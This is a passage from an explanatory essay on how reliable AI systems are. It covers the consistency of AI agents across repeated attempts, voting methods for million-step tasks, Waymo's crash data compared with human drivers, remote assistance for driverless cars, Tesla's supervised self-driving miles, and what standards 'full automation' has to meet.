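A 50 percent success rate can mean that a model succeeds half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR's results lie in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

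It is easier for users to plan around a task that a model always fails than one it fails now and then. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures outcome consistency, which is high if repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. A model that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so this measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks on which a model succeeded in all 20 attempts. They used 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the final records, so an attempt failed if the model changed the wrong customer's booking, even if its closing message sounded right.

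| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average, but by 30 points when all 20 attempts must succeed. If every task were equally hard for Claude Opus 5 and its attempts were independent, it would succeed 20 times in a row on 0.03 percent of tasks. It actually does so on 47.5 percent, so its failures are concentrated on particular tasks, much as a camera model's errors cluster on particular objects.

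Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89 percent of the tasks. Retrying would help a great deal if there were a way to identify the successful attempt. But Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts made valid changes to the records and ended normally, without an error message.

### A million steps without an error

When each step is easy to compare or check, even a fairly weak model can become extremely reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, then failed almost completely as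 more were added.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special reasoning training, and split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, a fresh copy of the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated this until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because they were more often wrong.

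If the right answer has probability p and there is only one alternative, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves on its own. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle. The system solved it without an error. If the moves are independent, that one run supports, by the rule of three, an error rate after voting of less than about three in a million moves.

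The formula assumes that errors in repeated answers are independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. Each position can be described completely in a few words, the supplied strategy determines the next move, and a computer can tell whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably. They mostly leave finding the plan, and splitting less orderly tasks into simple steps, to future work.

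Voting lowers accuracy if the model is usually wrong. If each vote is right 40 percent of the time, waiting until one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer 23 percent of the time, and waiting for a lead of ten gives it less than 2 percent of the time. An ordinary image classifier gains nothing from voting on one picture, because it gives the same label every time.

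## What does this imply for claims of full automation?

Even the largest models still make mistakes on rare cases, but whether that refutes "full automation" depends on what the phrase means. A self-driving car company may mean Level 4, in which the car needs no driver within set conditions, or Level 5, in which it needs no driver and has no such limits. Customers may also take the phrase to mean that the car never fails, which neither level requires.

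Because recognition is imperfect, that promise is false for every car now on public roads. Imperfect recognition is also strong evidence against any claim to have a Level 5 car already. Such a car would have to cope with every region's vehicles, signs, animals and driving habits, so its designers could not reduce the number of rare situations it faces by excluding some places. But this doesn't show that Level 5 is impossible, because the standard is a typical human driver, who also makes mistakes.

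The argument is weak against Level 4. The company chooses where its cars drive, the cars can slow down or ask for help when the software is unsure, and many labelling errors don't lead to a crash. The important question is how often the remaining errors hurt someone, and driverless cars have now covered enough miles to answer part of it.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

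Waymo calculates the human rate from police reports and traffic counts in the places where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The weighting matters because human injury-crash rates range from 2.03 per million miles in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police.

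The previous edition of the data covers 220.6 million miles to March 2026 and gives more detail. The ranges in the last column come from a standard calculation that allows for random variation in Waymo's counts but treats the human rates as exact.

| Crashes over 220.6 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
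| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 340 | 13 | 96% | 93–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% | 69–93% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66–94% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 139 | 73 | 48% | 34–59% |

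The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

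The IIHS study, published in July 2026, is also the best check on Waymo's own figures. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The 68 percent reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82 percent, but the IIHS counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, including those without injuries. The result may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own data put its injury crashes there 79 percent below the human rate.

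Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison included only people driving recent models, many of which have automatic braking. So Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

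### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote most of these analyses, and the company has a strong interest in the results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) traces the series from a 2024 paper covering 7.1 million miles to a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million, both by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. Both papers appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but not all of the later updates on the company's website have been peer reviewed. Outside researchers can still check them, because Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA and publishes a list of the crashes it counted.

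The adjustment for unreported crashes makes Waymo look better, but it accounts for only part of the reduction in injuries. Without it, the human injury rate in the March data would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 73 percent. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons don't use this adjustment and show reductions at least as large.

Some of Waymo's cars also drive empty, so they carry fewer people who could get hurt, but this probably explains little of the difference. Airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as injury crashes.

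A more serious objection is that the "average human driver" benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it uses this benchmark to measure its effect on the roads as they are now. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles those people drive. A passenger therefore can't use Waymo's table to determine whether a robotaxi is safer than a ride with a careful friend.

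The data also cover a limited range of conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that they come only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. None of the cities has much snow. The human benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't cover the driving that California banned in November 2026. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases such as a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

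Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a count that small could easily be one or six by chance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it lacks the miles for a statistically significant result. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three fatal crashes, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, that involved a Waymo car but did not appear to be Waymo's fault.

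The newspaper's headline also shows why crash counts should be compared with miles driven. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mainly because it had put more cars on the road. Of the 186 crashes it had reported there in 2026 by early October, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

Despite these objections, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. Several kinds of data show the same result, and the difference is much larger than any of the known biases. This supports a Level 4 claim for those streets, but not for freeways, snow, other cities or other companies' software.

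### What remote assistants do

Driverless cars still get help from people. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send its camera images to a remote assistant, which is a form of abstention. The assistant may answer a question or suggest a path, and the car's software then decides whether to follow the advice.

Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that assistants cannot steer or brake Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck must still be able to do something safe by itself, such as leave the freeway and stop. A Level 4 system can rely on people to finish a trip, but it must not need their help to avoid a crash.

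Tesla's assistants can do more. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Tesla told the senator that they do so only as a last resort, for example to move a car stuck in a bad place.

Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo did disclose that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, far too few to drive them all remotely. But that ratio is weak evidence of how often the cars request help. If each request takes 30 seconds and the assistants were busy a tenth of the time, they would handle one request for every 28 miles of driving. If they were busy half the time, they would handle one for every 6 miles.

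In its letter to the senator, Waymo also says that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant replies, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. Without the numbers, nobody outside the company can check how fast the rate has fallen. A falling rate would be useful evidence of progress towards Level 5, since it would show how many situations the software still cannot handle on its own.

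Remote assistants also make mistakes. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a case in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign out. All the companies had told the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. As with other forms of abstention, a car also won't request help when it is confidently wrong, such as when it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

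### Tesla's ten billion miles

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads, but it is Level 2 because the driver must watch constantly. Tesla has planned to collect enough data from customers' cars that the software eventually needs no supervision. The system's progress is a rough test of whether more data will enable it to handle rare cases.

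In January 2026, after Tesla had missed another deadline for unsupervised driving, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that this would take "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" (Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026)). According to TeslaMagz, a Tesla fan site, his reason was that reality has "a super long tail of complexity". The site also reports that he had earlier put the threshold for broad regulatory approval at about 6 billion miles. By January 2026, Tesla's fleet had already driven more than 7 billion miles.

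Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion FSD miles in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that customers' cars were covering about 29 million miles a day by then, twice as many as at the start of the year. Yet Carscoops found no sign that Tesla was close to releasing an unsupervised version of FSD to customers.

Musk called the miles necessary but didn't promise that they would be enough, so this doesn't strictly refute him. But there was never much reason to expect a sudden change at 10 billion miles. In the power-law example with b = 2, the missing mass shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the data, so going from 6 to 10 billion miles would reduce it by about 23 percent. That is a real but gradual improvement. The useful number would be how often the current software makes a dangerous mistake, which a count of miles doesn't measure.

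Tesla now runs cars without a driver, but as a taxi service in chosen places. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Tesla's Model Y robotaxis were operating in parts of Texas and Florida in September 2026. That month Tesla also began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, two-seat cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. In early October it moved the end of service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times, Musk said the service did not run later because Tesla was "trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

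A car may miss a kitten that blends into the road partly because its sensors don't capture enough information, as with the grey shape in the fog, so more training may not help much. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, whereas Waymo's also carry lidar, which works in the dark. Restricting the service's hours is a sensible response, and that restriction makes it a Level 4 service instead of a Level 5 one.

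NHTSA has several open inquiries into Tesla's automation:

- One concerns Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog and dust. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA has looked at nine crashes and has upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which means that it considers the problem possibly real and significant.
- NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an examination of how Tesla concluded that a car without pedals or mirrors meets federal safety standards. It does not concern how well the software drives.
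- NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers a petition, supported by three video links, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The agency has yet to decide whether to grant it.

None of these has led to a finding that the driverless software is defective.

### Why supervised miles do not show unsupervised safety

Ten billion miles is about 37 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026. But Tesla's customers were supervising, so a crash normally required two failures, one by the software and one by the person. If the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash f times per million miles, and the driver misses a share m of these mistakes, the crash rate from this cause is

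f × m.

Suppose a supervised fleet has one such crash per 10 million miles. If drivers catch 99 percent of the software's dangerous mistakes, the software would crash once per 100,000 miles without them. If drivers catch only half, it would crash once per 5 million miles. The supervised crash rate is the same in both cases, but without drivers the first system would crash 50 times as often as the second.

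A company could estimate f from the moments when drivers took over. However, many drivers take over because the car is slow or is about to miss a turn, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't. Drivers also choose when to use the system. If they switch it off before difficult junctions or in heavy rain, the supervised miles leave out some conditions that a driverless car would face.

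Supervised miles are still valuable for training, since a large fleet encounters many rare objects and its drivers' corrections show where the software goes wrong. But to find out how safe a car is without a supervisor, a company has to measure how it performs without one. It can begin on easy roads at low speeds, where mistakes do less harm.

### When a better system is more dangerous

Drivers stop watching closely when nothing goes wrong for a long time, so improving the software can increase m. Suppose a poor system makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles. Its driver sees one every few days, stays alert, and misses only one in 1,000, which leads to a crash every 100,000 miles. A system 100 times better makes one such mistake every 10,000 miles, or about one a year for a typical driver. If a driver who has come to trust it misses one mistake in five, the car crashes every 50,000 miles,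 twice as often as with the poor system.

These numbers are invented, and a driver who missed only one mistake in 50 would be much safer with the better system. But overreliance on automation is well documented. The NTSB listed it in its findings on both Tesla crashes with trailers, and the operator in Tempe was a paid professional whose only job was to watch. Waymo saw the same problem when it was still part of Google and employees were supervising a motorway system it was testing. In 2017 its chief executive, John Krafcik, said that cameras in the cars had filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company gave up on driver assistance and worked only on cars that need no driver.

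A driving system is most dangerous at intermediate reliability, when it works well enough that its driver stops paying attention but still fails often enough to kill somebody. People watch a bad system closely, and an extremely good one doesn't need them to. Cameras that check where the driver is looking reduce the risk, but they can't detect whether somebody who is looking at the road is also thinking about it.

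A product's name can make overreliance worse. Drivers have less reason to watch the road if they believe that the car drives itself, as the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" both suggest. Markey's office accuses Tesla of misleading consumers with such names. According to Land Line, a law that California passed in 2022 "effectively bans" Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars there. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and the department dropped the suspension in February 2026.

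An aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot to supervise it, as defenders of the name point out, but pilots train for years to do so, and they usually have much longer to react than a driver approaching the side of a trailer.

### A perfect driver or a careful one

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, argues that rare cases are the main obstacle to general autonomy. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he described a Tesla approaching a person who was carrying a stop sign in the middle of a road. The driver had to take over because the car recognised neither the person, who was partly hidden by the sign, nor the sign, which was out of its usual place. Marcus thinks such systems mostly recognise patterns similar to those in their training data. Because new situations will keep arising that don't resemble that data, he expects that more data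 alone will not be enough, and wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit reasoning about objects and rules.

Much of the evidence on rare inputs supports his view. Models learn rare cases slowly, fixes often miss variants of the same failure, and driverless cars are still limited to chosen cities and depend on detailed maps and remote assistants. Nobody has shown a car that can handle an unfamiliar country as a visiting driver would.

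His argument is much less convincing against driverless taxis in a single city. Waymo says its cars have driven more than 300 human lifetimes' worth of miles. Over that distance, they would routinely meet events that one person might see once in a lifetime, and they could hardly have 82 percent fewer injury crashes if they regularly failed to handle them. Waymo's cars may recognise some strange objects less well than people do and still be safer overall, because they never drink, text or fall asleep.

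Others argue that perfection is the wrong test. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, and a car that prevented most of those deaths would be worth having even if it sometimes made mistakes that no human would. Waymo cites RAND simulations in which introducing automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more injuries than waiting many years for much safer ones. This policy works only if the cars are safer at the start, which is hard to establish before they are in service.

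Marcus's argument is mainly about Level 5 and the comparison with human drivers is mainly about Level 4, so both could be right. They do conflict over expansion to new cities. A good record in Phoenix is evidence about Denver if the rare cases in each new city are mostly variations on familiar ones. If each city has its own rare cases, the company has to build that record again, and residents bear some of the risk while it does. Waymo's record in five cities supports the first view for city streets, but its trouble in freeway construction zones shows that experience doesn't always carry over.

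Averages also don't show who bears the risk. Suppose a new fleet halves total deaths but kills more people in wheelchairs than human drivers did, because few wheelchair users appeared in its training data. The fleet would be safer overall, but the people it endangered could reasonably object. A fair comparison with human drivers therefore has to include the risks to different groups of road users as well as the total.

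The UK has written the human standard into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. The Act does not require that a vehicle never fail. But a careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average human driver used as Waymo's benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

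Waymo's cars might well be at least as safe as careful drivers on the streets where they drive now. Nobody has measured careful drivers' injury crash rate, but if it were half the average, or about 1.9 per million miles, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64 percent lower. Careful drivers would need a rate 82 percent below the average to match Waymo, and they can't avoid every crash that somebody else causes.

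The Act requires a self-driving vehicle to travel legally as well as safely, without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. A car that kept driving past stopped school buses would therefore not qualify, even if its injury rate were low.
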